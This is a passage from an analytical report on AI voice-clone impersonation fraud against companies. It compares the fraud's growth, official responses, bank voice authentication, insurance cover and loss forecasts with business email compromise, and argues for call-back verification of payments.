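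A company can acknowledge a risk without acting on it. The researchers also tried to find out what companies were doing, and 71 of the 100 largest reported at least one measure against AI risks. But the companies so rarely tied a measure to a particular risk that the researchers gave up on matching them. Only 68 of the 100 had named any specific risk, so at least three reported measures without naming a specific risk.

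Saeri and colleagues stress that silence doesn't prove neglect. A company may require call-backs for every new account and see no reason to mention it to shareholders. This caveat is especially important for AI impersonation, because the best defense is an ordinary payment rule that nobody would describe as an AI measure. The documents show how few companies outside finance consider the fraud important enough to mention, but not how many would be fooled.

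### Official warnings, dated against those for BEC

The first known theft by AI impersonation took place in March 2019. In March 2021, the FBI sent industry a notice predicting that criminals would almost certainly use synthetic media within 12 to 18 months. The notice described the imitation of a company's employees as a development of business email compromise. In February 2022, the FBI warned more specifically about deepfake audio in fake meetings.

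In September 2023 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency CISA jointly advised organizations to verify identities during live calls and to rehearse their response to a fake. Hong Kong police publicized the theft from Arup in February 2024.

Financial regulators responded later. In October 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to the banks and insurers it supervises about AI-enabled impersonation, but the letter imposed no new requirements. The US Treasury's FinCEN issued an alert in November 2024 that listed warning signs and gave banks a label to use in suspicious activity reports, as it had for BEC in 2016. Much of the alert concerned fake identity documents used to open accounts. In March 2025 Singapore's police, central bank and cyber security agency issued a joint advisory about video meetings with fake executives.

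The table sets the main dates beside those for BEC, counting from mid-2010 for BEC and from March 2019 for AI impersonation.

| Step | BEC | Years | AI impersonation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known cases | Mid-2010 | 0 | March 2019 | 0 |
| First public warning | December 2013 | 3.4 | March 2021 | 2.0 |
| First published count | January 2015 | 4.6 | April 2026 | 7.1 |
| First dedicated countermeasure | 2015 (freezes on money sent abroad) | about 5 | None known | over 7.7 |
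| Treasury label for bank reports | September 2016 | 6.2 | November 2024 | 5.7 |
| Wide use of controls | By January 2026, calls to payees at large US organizations | at most 15.5 | Unknown for calls to the boss | – |

Officials warned companies sooner this time. They may also have had an easier start, because an insurer told a newspaper about the 2019 case within five months, while the BEC complaints of 2010 went unrecognized for years. The Treasury was only about six months faster.

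The FBI published its first AI count in April 2026. It took two and a half years longer to appear than the FBI's count of business email compromise had, and it is worse because it includes any complaint that mentions AI.

The existing freeze also works after a call from a cloned voice, so a special AI team would have little to do. The empty row for a dedicated countermeasure is therefore less alarming than it looks.

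Warnings also have to reach people and change what they do. In the British survey, 58 percent of businesses recognized at least one government cyber security campaign or guide when the interviewer named it. Of those, 46 percent had done nothing in response and 38 percent had made a change, which is 22 percent of all businesses. Advice about cloned voices is newer and narrower than general cyber security advice, and has probably reached fewer businesses.

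### Voice recognition at banks

If a familiar voice no longer proves identity, banks that identify customers by voice should have changed their practice. These banks store a mathematical summary of a customer's voice and compare it with the voice on each later call to prevent account takeover.

Journalists have used cloned voices to get past such systems. In February 2023, Vice reporter Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account. The BBC reported similar results with two British banks in November 2024. In March 2024, when OpenAI described its own voice-cloning tool, it called for banks to phase out voice authentication. New York's October 2024 letter advised firms to avoid voice, video and text messages as proof of identity and to use methods such as physical security keys.

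At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication for large transfers.

Banks have reasonable grounds for using voice recognition. It replaced security questions, such as a mother's maiden name, whose answers criminals can look up or buy, and HSBC said in 2021 that its system had kept about £249 million from telephone fraudsters. Many banks also check the phone number and the customer's behavior, so a cloned voice alone may not be enough to get into an account. But the case for voice recognition gets weaker each year as cloning gets cheaper, and it doesn't justify approving a large transfer on a voice match alone. By mid-2025, more than two years after Cox's demonstration, banks had only partly changed their practice, and New York's regulator had advised against voice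 authentication but not banned it.

### What insurers will pay for

Insurance terms are another sign of whether practice has changed, because insurers have to write down which losses they cover. A crime policy may not cover every theft, though companies often assume it does. Insurers have argued that a payment approved by the company's own staff is not theft by hacking, and some courts have agreed.

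Apache, an American oil company, learned this after a fraud in 2013. A caller posing as a supplier asked it to change the supplier's bank details, and an employee told the caller to put the request on letterhead. The criminals emailed a letter, Apache's staff called the number on it to verify the request, and the company sent about $7 million to the new account, only part of which it recovered. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the computer fraud section of Apache's insurance policy didn't cover the rest, because the email was only incidental to payments the company had authorized. Other appeals courts sided with policyholders in 2018, under differently worded policies.

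Insurers responded by selling separate cover for "social engineering" fraud. The limits are usually low, often between $100,000 and $250,000, and many policies require the company to verify the request through another channel before paying. A policy with a $100,000 limit would repay a little over half of Daniel's $180,000, or nothing if he had skipped a call the policy required.

Such a condition is probably more effective than another warning, because a finance director reads it when the policy comes up for renewal and knows what ignoring it could cost. Insurance terms have also begun to mention AI. In March 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition extended its funds transfer cover to fraudulent instructions that use deepfakes. Euler Hermes had paid for the first known case five years earlier, under a policy that evidently covered it without mentioning AI.

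In the British survey, 47 percent of businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, mostly as part of a wider policy, and 22 percent of the people responsible for cyber security didn't know whether their business was insured. Some interviewees said that insurers expected them to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates, so a company could meet all five requirements and still wire money to a criminal using a cloned voice.

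### Why companies spend too little

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting researchers at the University of Maryland, published a simple model of how much a company should spend on security. The company faces a loss *L* with yearly probability *v*. Spending *z* lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best *z* minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss.

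Suppose Tarn Valley has a 2 percent chance each year of losing $180,000 to someone impersonating its boss, so its expected annual loss is $3,600. Suppose also that spending $1,000 on prevention halves that probability and spending $2,000 cuts it to a third. The probability is then *v* ÷ (1 + *z*/1,000), where *v* is the probability with no spending and *z* is the number of dollars spent.

| Yearly spending | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
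|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.00% | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| $900 | 1.05% | $1,895 | $2,795 |
| $2,000 | 0.67% | $1,200 | $3,200 |
| $4,000 | 0.40% | $720 | $4,720 |

The exact optimum is 1,000 × (√(*vL*/1,000) − 1), which is about $897, or a quarter of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of such curves, the best spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Other researchers have since found curves for which it does, so the limit is a rule of thumb. In the model, it makes sense to accept some risk, so a company that suffers a fraud hasn't necessarily spent too little.

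It also shows how a company can go wrong by relying on official figures. The FBI's 24,768 BEC complaints for 2025 equal about 0.4 percent of the roughly six million American companies with employees. If Ruth takes that as her company's risk, the expected loss is $720 and the formula gives a negative number, so her best choice appears to be spending nothing. If the true risk is 2 percent, that mistake costs her company about $800 a year on average. Complaint counts that miss most cases therefore lead even careful managers to underspend.

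Companies also ignore losses that fall on others. A criminal who gets into Ruth's mailbox can use it to defraud her customers. If the customers' losses raise the total expected loss by half, spending about $1,320 would be best for everyone together, but Tarn Valley still has reason to spend only $900. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added such outside costs to the model in 2015 and concluded that private companies will underspend unless someone makes them bear more of those costs.

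Companies seem to respond more to experience than to advice. In the British survey, 61 percent of businesses that had identified a breach or attack did something to prevent another, compared with the 38 percent that changed something after seeing government guidance. The two groups differ, and the most common action was a change to training or staffing, so this is only rough evidence that firms spend after a loss. One charity told interviewers that people ask many questions after a breach, but the money to prevent it had not been available beforehand.

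However, most experience with attacks is misleading, because the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0. An organization that has dealt with hundreds of clumsy emails at no cost has good evidence that attacks usually cost little, but very little evidence about the rare attack that is expensive.

### When waiting makes sense

Companies that hold back may have a good reason. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that delaying a security purchase can be rational when the threat is uncertain and the money can't be recovered.

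For example, a company might be considering a $20,000 deepfake detector. There is an even chance that fake calls will become common, in which case the detector would save $50,000 over its life, and an even chance that they will stay rare and it will save nothing. Buying now is worth $5,000 on average (half of $50,000, minus $20,000). If the company waits a year, it can see whether fake calls have become common before deciding. If they have, it would lose $10,000 of the savings by waiting but still gain $20,000 after paying for the detector. If they have not, it would spend nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $10,000 on average, twice as much as buying now.

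Many companies seem to reason this way. In the IRONSCALES survey, 71 percent called deepfake defense a top priority for the next 12 to 18 months, but 37 percent had started paying for it. IRONSCALES attributes the gap to buyers waiting for more mature products. Only 17 percent of AFP's respondents use AI against payments fraud, and the others mostly cite immature technology, cost and satisfaction with existing controls. Caution about buying a detector is sensible, since detectors do worse on unfamiliar voice models.

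The argument fails if every company waits to learn from someone else's loss and the victims keep quiet, because then nobody learns much. Victims rarely publicize these thefts, and the first official count took seven years.

It also doesn't apply to call-backs, which cost little, need no new product and stop the email version of the fraud as well. If Tarn Valley checks 100 new or changed accounts a year, at ten minutes each and $40 an hour, the calls cost about $670. Assuming they always work, they pay for themselves if the company's yearly chance of a $180,000 fraud is above 0.37 percent, or 0.74 percent if they work half the time. The FBI's complaint rate for the average American company is about 0.4 percent. Most of those companies have fewer than ten employees, and many fraud victims never file a complaint, so the risk is very likely higher at a company of ninety people that regularly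 wires money abroad.

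## Forecasts: how fast AI impersonation may spread, and what delay costs

Ruth could write a call-back rule for Tarn Valley this week, but most of the benefit would come in later years, so the rule's value depends on how common the fraud becomes. Forecasts about AI and fraud are easy to find, but few cover the impersonation of companies, and fewer still are worded so that anyone can check them afterwards.

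### How earlier forecasts turned out

In February 2019 University College London (UCL) gathered 31 people from universities, companies, police forces and government to rate crimes that AI might make easier. They rated each crime's harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty to defeat. The organizers added achievability to difficulty, and harm to profit, then ranked each crime by the lower sum, so a crime had to be both likely and damaging to rank high. Faked audio and video of real people ranked first among 18 categories (UCL, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat*, 2020).

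The forecast was timely, since the theft from the British energy company came a month after the workshop. Participants also expected scripted fakes to give way to fakes that can hold a conversation, which is roughly the change from the Arup meeting to the calls that prosecutors allege in New York. They were less accurate about victims. They scored impersonation lowest on profit because they thought criminals would find individuals easier to fool than institutions, yet AI-tagged BEC losses in 2025 were six times the losses from scams that imitated relatives in distress. Nobody can score the accuracy of the ranking as a whole, because it gives no amounts, sets no deadline beyond a horizon of up to 15 years, and covers crimes that have no common scale, such as fake news, blackmail and the use of driverless cars as weapons.

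In May 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte projected that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. It scored each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud for exposure to AI and gave each a growth rate under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. Deloitte's short account of the method leaves out the scores and rates, which rested partly on the judgment of its fraud specialists.

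The starting figure matters most for reading this forecast, because it covers almost all internet crime losses reported to the FBI, whether or not AI played any part. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) put the rise in those losses at 33 percent for 2024, which implies a total of about $12.5 billion for 2023, close to Deloitte's figure. At Deloitte's stated growth rate of 32 percent a year, losses would reach $37 billion in 2027. Reaching $40 billion would take 34 percent a year.

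| Year | Deloitte's path at 32% a year | All losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | about $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $16.2 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 2026 | $28.3 billion | due about April 2027 |
| 2027 | $37.3 billion | due about April 2028 |

The $40 billion forecast has held up well so far as a forecast of all internet crime. Growth in losses slowed to 26 percent in 2025, according to *FBI 2025 Crime Report* (Leo, 2026), so reaching $40 billion would now take 38 percent growth in each of the next two years. It is almost impossible to check as a forecast of what AI adds. Even if all $893 million in AI-tagged losses for 2025 were new, they would make up about a tenth of the rise in total losses since 2023. Investment fraud accounts for nearly half of the rise.

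People still quote this forecast. Ferraro (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee, repeated that generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach $40 billion", up from $12.3 billion. A senator could easily have concluded that AI-enabled fraud had already reached $12.3 billion in 2023.

Deloitte also put losses from email fraud that uses generative AI at about $11.5 billion by 2027, if criminals adopt the technology aggressively. This forecast is closer to our subject, but it can be read in at least three ways. If it means losses in 2027 alone, BEC losses would have to almost double in both 2026 and 2027. If it means total losses from 2023 to 2027, BEC victims had already lost $8.8 billion by the end of 2025, and a typical 2026 would bring the total to the forecast amount. It could also mean only losses from emails that AI wrote, which nobody counts.

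In a later forecast, Deloitte expects consumer losses from authorized payment fraud to grow from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or $18.2 billion in an aggressive scenario. These figures imply annual growth of 16 and 22 percent, well below the 32 percent in the earlier projection. The 2024 figure is Deloitte's own estimate from 20 categories of consumer complaints, so anyone checking the forecast in 2029 will first have to repeat that estimate with 2028 data.

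The security company Trend Micro also compared different measures. It predicted losses of about $9 billion from BEC in 2018, and noted in its *FBI Report* that the FBI's new figure of $12.5 billion exceeded the prediction by over $3 billion. But the FBI's figure was a running total of exposed losses since 2013. Adjusted BEC losses for 2018 were $1.3 billion.

### Forecasting platforms

Public forecasting sites have clearer terms, since someone has to settle each question. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the total monetary value of victim losses* (2019), forecasters predicted the total the FBI would report for 2019, after a 2018 total of $2.7 billion. The final forecast put 100% probability on $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. Fortune (2020) reported a total of $3.5 billion and 467,000 complaints, and the site settled the question in the next band up. The Brier score adds up the squared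 gaps between the probabilities and the outcome, so a forecast that puts 100% on the wrong band scores 2, the worst possible result. The miss was tiny in dollars, and the main mistake was leaving no probability for the next band.

Good Judgment Open's forecasters did better on *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022). They gave an 81 percent chance that the 2022 total would reach $9 billion, and it did. Only 30 and 35 people answered the two questions, far fewer than usual for the site.

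The totals were also hard to predict for scobbs, who has charted the FBI's figures for more than 20 years. A month before the 2024 report came out, when the year was already over, scobbs predicted losses of $14.5 billion. The actual figure was $2 billion higher (scobbs, 2025, *2024 sets a record for cybercrime losses*). The next prediction, of more than $20 billion for 2025, was right (scobbs, 2026, *Internet crime losses triple in three years*).

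None of those questions mentions AI. Two others do, and they show why a question's wording matters more than the crowd's forecast. In Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), 211 forecasters gave a 75 percent chance that such a deepfake would make the front page of a major news source, and the question resolved yes. But "successful" and "real damage" are open to interpretation, and one front-page story is weak evidence of how often such deepfakes occur.

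Manifold's *Will AI impersonation on social media cause a minimum of $50M+* has the opposite problem. In May 2026 the price implied a 74 percent chance of yes, with hardly anyone trading. The terms require Fortune 500 companies to disclose at least $50 million in losses during 2026, explicitly attributed to AI impersonation on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok or Bluesky. Victims rarely disclose anything, and the corporate thefts in the public record came by phone, email, WhatsApp and video meeting, none of which is on the list. The question should resolve no unless a large disclosure arrives before it closes on December 31. The few traders were probably reacting to the headline.

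The clearest forecast still awaiting a result is in Yoon, Lewis and Heaton's *2026 Predictions*, where Heaton expects the losses the FBI reports for 2026 to be more than 50 percent above 2025's, or over $31.3 billion. The FBI should publish the figure about April 2027. Heaton argues that criminals who adopted AI early will show up in the 2026 figures and that the large criminal operations will follow in 2027 or 2028. Other industry forecasts can't be proved wrong by any loss figure. For example, Experian's for 2026, covered by Fortune (2026), ranks "machine-to-machine mayhem" first among the threats to companies.

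So the record offers no tested forecast of AI impersonation against companies. Anyone who wants one has to build it.

### Applying BEC's early growth

The simplest forecast assumes that AI impersonation will grow as BEC did. It requires a starting loss and a choice of which year in BEC's history corresponds to 2025.

Three BEC years could reasonably be matched to 2025. The FBI's BEC loss series starts in 2014, as its AI series starts in 2025. In 2015 the FBI began listing complaints and losses together in its annual tables. And 2016 was about six years after the first BEC complaints, as 2025 was six years after the first known voice-clone theft. Over the next three years, BEC losses grew 3.0-fold from 2014, 5.3-fold from 2015 and 4.9-fold from 2016. Over five years, they grew about 7.9-fold, 7.6-fold (using the unrounded 2020 loss of $1,867 million) and 6.6-fold, so the choice of starting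 year matters little over the longer period.

The starting loss matters far more. For starting losses, the table uses the $30 million in AI-tagged BEC complaints, then the middle and high estimates, which allow for victims who never mentioned AI. "Average pace" is BEC's growth of 29 percent a year from 2015 to 2025.

| Losses in 2025 | 2028, average pace | 2028, early pace | 2030, early pace |
|---|---|---|---|
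| $30 million | $65 million | $90–160 million | $200–240 million |
| $91 million | $195 million | $270–480 million | $600–720 million |
| $303 million | $650 million | $0.9–1.6 billion | $2.0–2.4 billion |

The forecast varies tenfold with the starting loss but less than twofold with the choice of match. Most disagreement about how fast this fraud will spread therefore comes from disagreement about how much of it already exists. The bottom row's forecast for 2030 is also hard to believe, because it would put AI impersonation losses at about two-thirds or more of all BEC losses today.

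Surfshark, which sells privacy software, reports $897 million in deepfake fraud, $356 million of it from businesses, but this total can't serve as a yearly base for forecasts. It combines several years and countries, and counts potential losses that may never have occurred. Its examples include the $35 million Hong Kong branch manager case from 2020 and $138.5 million in potential losses from faked identity images in Indonesian loan applications. The total is close to the FBI's $893 million only by coincidence.

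The choice of loss measure can mislead as badly. According to an FBI alert quoted by Security Affairs, exposed BEC losses rose 2,370 percent between January 2015 and December 2016. Adjusted losses rose 60 percent from 2014 to 2016. A forecast that extended the growth in exposed losses would have been far too high.

BEC is also a questionable precedent because people remember it for having grown so much. Other frauds in the FBI's figures give a wider range. Romance fraud losses grew about 17 percent a year between 2015 and 2025, and investment fraud losses grew about 75 percent a year between 2017 and 2025. Over three years, losses would multiply by 1.6 at the romance fraud rate, 2.1 at BEC's average rate and 5.4 at the investment fraud rate. All three frauds became large enough to attract attention. Including frauds that died out would lower the range, but nobody has compiled those cases.

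### Fitting an S-curve

Growth rates can't go on forever, and a diffusion curve has a ceiling built in. The standard version comes from Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, who published it in 1969 to forecast sales of new household products. Let *F* be the share of eventual users who have taken up a method. In Bass's model, the rate at which the remaining people take it up is

*p* + *q* × *F*

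The parameter *p*, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people start without any influence from others. The parameter *q*, the coefficient of imitation, measures how strongly each new group of users draws in the rest. For fraud, *p* covers criminals who think of a method themselves, and *q* covers those who copy it, buy a kit or join a group that uses it. Solving for the share at time *t* gives

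*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) ÷ (1 + (*q*/*p*) × e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

Nobody can count the criminals who use BEC, so fitting the model to it requires assuming that yearly losses are proportional to their number. The yearly loss is then *M* × *F*(*t*), where *M* is the ceiling on yearly losses. Two years missing from the series can be filled in. For 2022, Deloitte cites an FBI figure of about $2.7 billion. For 2021, subtracting the other years from the $17.1 billion that Britton (2025), in *2024 FBI IC3 Report*, gives for the decade to 2024 leaves roughly $2.4 billion.

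Counting from mid-2010, a curve with a ceiling of $3.1 billion, *p* of about 0.005 and *q* of about 0.55 fits the whole series fairly well. It misses by about $150 million in a typical year and by the most in 2020, when growth slowed. The curve's growth in dollars peaks around the start of 2019. This is a rough fit by hand, and a statistician could improve on it.

The trouble is that the fit depends on having seen the curve flatten. Imagine a forecaster in spring 2019 who had losses for 2014 to 2018 and nothing later. Both of these curves would have looked acceptable:

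| Year | Actual BEC loss | Ceiling of $3 billion | Ceiling of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $226 million | $99 million | $111 million |
| 2015 | $246 million | $208 million | $210 million |
| 2016 | $361 million | $413 million | $390 million |
| 2017 | $676 million | $761 million | $711 million |
| 2018 | $1,298 million | $1,257 million | $1,279 million |
| 2025 | $3,047 million | $2,978 million | $22,489 million |

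The first curve has *p* at 0.0013 and *q* at 0.75, and the second has *p* at 0.0002 and *q* at 0.60. The curve with the $30 billion ceiling fits the five known years slightly better, typically missing by $58 million, compared with $76 million for the other. But its forecast for 2025 is more than seven times too high. Early in an S-curve, losses grow almost exponentially whatever the ceiling is, so the early figures contain almost no information about the ceiling.

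AI impersonation is harder to forecast because there is only one year of figures to estimate three unknowns. A forecaster could borrow *p* and *q* from BEC and count from March 2019. That would put 2025 at about a fifth of the ceiling, so yearly losses would level off at five times the starting loss, or between $150 million and $1.5 billion. But this range is only the guess about the starting loss multiplied by five, and it assumes that criminals copy voice cloning as quickly as they copied fake invoices.

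### When using AI pays

Growth rates and curves describe how a method spreads, but not why criminals choose it. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that a criminal who wants money will use an attack only if its average gain exceeds its cost. The average must include failed attempts, and the cost must include finding victims and turning access into cash.

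A group that already commits BEC faces a narrower choice. It should add AI impersonation when

*s*₂ × *G*₂ − *C*₂ > *s*₁ × *G*₁ − *C*₁

Here *s* is the success rate per company approached, *G* is the average payout and *C* is the cost per approach. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the old and new methods. Suppose an email approach costs $40, one in 100 succeeds, and the payout is $123,000, the FBI's average BEC loss. The expected profit is $1,190 per approach. If adding a call with a cloned voice costs another $10, it pays for itself with one extra success in 12,300 approaches.

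The software is cheap enough to run. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the computing power needed for campaigns including voice-cloning fraud and found that nearly all of them would run on consumer hardware. Ten older data-center chips, which cost thousands of dollars secondhand, would be enough for even the highest estimate for any campaign. The study didn't test whether the campaigns would fool anyone.

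By this arithmetic every BEC group should already be cloning voices, but complaint counts and criminal forums show little sign of it. Under-counting may explain part of the gap. The arithmetic also ignores that a live call needs an operator who speaks the language well and knows the company, and that a cloned call can lower the success rate as well as raise it. The Ferrari executive's question about a book ended a fraud that might have survived by text message.

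Moving the money may matter more. Herley says recruiting money mules is the limiting factor in bank password theft, because each mule is good for only one or two transfers before the bank notices. Suppose a BEC group has 20 usable accounts and each can take one payment of $123,000, so the group can steal at most $2.46 million. To reach that limit by email, it needs 2,000 approaches, which cost $80,000 in total. If cloned calls double the success rate, it needs 1,000 approaches at $50 each, or $50,000. Doubling the success rate therefore raises profit by only about 1 percent, while persuading each victim to send 10 percent more would raise profit by about 10 percent.

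A group short of mule accounts therefore has reason to save the cloned voice for companies that can send a great deal at once. That fits the high average loss in the FBI's AI-tagged BEC complaints and the multimillion-dollar thefts in the New York indictment. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) likewise argues that criminals who spend effort on each victim must pick victims whose value is well above average and visible from outside. If accounts are the limit, total losses will grow more slowly than the technology improves, and closing mule accounts will reduce losses more than any deepfake detector.

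Cheaper attacks could also let criminals target smaller companies. Herley points out that a criminal can't see in advance who will pay. If one company in 10,000 would pay, and he needs one approach in 20 to succeed, he must find a trait that is 500 times more common among the companies that would pay than among the rest. Few such traits exist, so most companies that would pay are never approached. If AI made approaches so cheap that one success in 200 was enough, the trait would need to be only 50 times more common.

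### Where the BEC analogy holds and where it fails

AI impersonation most resembles business email compromise (BEC) in its mechanics. Criminals who imitate a boss by voice still need the wire transfers, mule accounts and cover stories used in BEC, so whatever limited the growth of BEC should limit AI impersonation too.

AI impersonation could spread faster than BEC did because the tools are cheaper and easier to copy than anything BEC groups had in 2013, and forum members took up AI coding tools within weeks once they worked well. Calls to payees, name checks and the FBI's freeze team already exist and could slow its spread. But the first two do little against someone impersonating a boss, which is where a cloned voice helps most.

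The most important difference is that BEC losses in 2014 were mostly new, while a cloned voice may only replace an email that would have worked anyway. Total BEC losses rose by $100 million between 2023 and 2025, and the middle estimate for AI impersonation in 2025 is $91 million. The published figures fit two explanations. Either most of the AI losses were additional and the rest of BEC barely grew in those two years, or most of them would have happened anyway and AI has so far changed criminals' methods but hardly increased the total stolen.

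A reasonable central forecast is that US losses to AI impersonation will be roughly $200 million to $500 million in 2028, compared with about $3 billion for all BEC now. This assumes the middle estimate of 2025 losses and a growth rate between BEC's average and its early pace. Perhaps half of the 2028 losses would be money that criminals would have stolen by email anyway, but that share is a guess. Starting from the low or high estimate for 2025 instead would lower or raise the forecast by a factor of three.

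### What three years of delay costs

If losses grow at a yearly rate *g*, a delay of *d* years multiplies the yearly loss by (1 + *g*)^*d*. At BEC's growth rate of 29 percent, a three-year delay multiplies it by 1.29³, or about 2.15, so a fraud that costs $91 million a year would cost about $195 million a year.

The multiplier depends heavily on when the delay occurs. BEC losses grew 5.3-fold in the three years after 2015, but only 1.1-fold in the three years after 2022. A three-year delay starting in 2015 did far more harm than one starting in 2022, but officials could not have known this from the figures available at the time.

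It also gives the size of the problem at the end of the wait, while a budget needs the cost of waiting, which is the money an earlier response would have saved. Suppose a control would halve losses from AI impersonation, and organizations could adopt it at the start of 2027 or of 2030. Starting from $91 million in 2025 and growing 29 percent a year, losses would be $151 million in 2027, $195 million in 2028 and $252 million in 2029. Adopting the control in 2027 instead of 2030 would save about $300 million.

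| Losses in 2025 | Cost of delay at 10% growth | At 29% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $61 million | $100 million | $356 million |
| $91 million | $182 million | $299 million | $1.1 billion |
| $303 million | $607 million | $997 million | $3.6 billion |

The 90 percent column uses BEC's pace in 2017 and 2018, which lasted only those two years. The bottom right figure is unrealistic because it implies that losses from AI impersonation in 2029 would exceed losses from all BEC today.

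The calculation leaves out ordinary BEC, which call-backs also stop. If wider use of call-backs cut all BEC losses by just 10 percent, and those losses stayed at $3 billion a year, a three-year delay would cost about $900 million. That is three times the middle figure for AI impersonation alone. Ordinary BEC is therefore the best reason to adopt call-backs quickly, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

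The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. The dilemma applies far more to deepfake detectors than to a call-back rule, which companies can easily drop if it turns out to be pointless.

### Crime harvests

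BEC fits well with a pattern that the British criminologist Ken Pease called a "crime harvest." A company launches a product with little thought for crime, criminals exploit it, and makers or governments then retrofit a fix. The usual example is cars, which thieves could start easily for decades until European rules made electronic immobilizers compulsory in new cars in 1998. In the UCL announcement, Shane Johnson urged policymakers to anticipate threats so that they could act before new crime harvests occur.

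BEC exploited fast payments that went to an account number without anyone checking the name. The fraud grew fastest in 2017 and 2018, and the fixes came during that growth or after it, with the domestic freeze team in 2018 and British name checks in 2020. If AI impersonation follows the same pattern, the main response will arrive after its fastest growth. Pease would have expected the lack of a dedicated countermeasure so far.

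AI impersonation may depart from this pattern in one respect. A car maker can fit an immobilizer to its next model. Companies that sell voice cloning can require proof of the speaker's consent, but they can't recall free software that already runs on a criminal's computer. Safeguards therefore have to be added to the payment process, which banks and employers still control. Many of these safeguards already exist, so organizations have an unusual chance to act before the fraud becomes widespread, though whether they do depends more on using them routinely than on inventing new ones.

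### Indicators to watch

The FBI's report on 2026, due about April 2027, will give the first growth rate for AI-tagged complaints. The number of complaints is a better guide than the dollars lost, because a single large theft could double the loss figure. There were 135 AI-tagged BEC complaints in 2025, so the 2026 count would be 149 at 10 percent growth, 174 at BEC's average growth rate, and 257 at its fastest. Chance could move the count by a dozen or more, so a result between 150 and 215 would do little to show which of these rates is closest.

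| When | Indicator | Latest value | Raise the forecast if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2027 | Organizations hit by payments fraud that report a deepfake attempt (AFP) | 7% | 11% or more | 3% or less |
| About April 2027 | AI-tagged BEC complaints (FBI) | 135 | above 215 | below 150 |
| About April 2027 | All BEC losses (FBI) | $3.05 billion | above $3.9 billion | below $3.05 billion |
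| About April 2027 | Average loss in AI-tagged BEC complaints (FBI) | $224,000 | below $150,000 while complaints rise | higher, with complaints flat |
| End of 2027 | Sellers or tutorials for voice fraud against companies on criminal forums | none found | several established sellers | still none |
| Spring 2028 | Organizations that use a passcode known only to the two parties (AFP) | 42% | no change | 50% or more |

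The AFP thresholds allow for the survey's size, since a change of two or three points could be chance. A falling average loss matters because it would mean criminals had begun using cloned voices on smaller companies, as one would expect from Herley's reasoning as the cost drops.

If the complaint count passes 215, BEC's early growth rate becomes the better guide, and the 2028 forecast should rise to the top of the range, near $500 million. If the count stays below 150, growth of about 10 percent is more likely, and the forecast falls to about $120 million. If AI-tagged complaints rise steeply while total BEC losses stay flat, the forecast for AI impersonation should rise, but the estimate of the harm it adds should not.

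Victims will also mention AI more often as they hear more about it, even if criminals don't use it more. One check is whether the tag grows as quickly in frauds that don't require imitating a particular person. The New York case could be more useful than any count because, if it goes to trial, the evidence may show how many of the thousands of companies received a cloned call and how many of those paid. That would be the first success rate for this fraud from outside a laboratory, and it could replace the most uncertain number in every calculation here.
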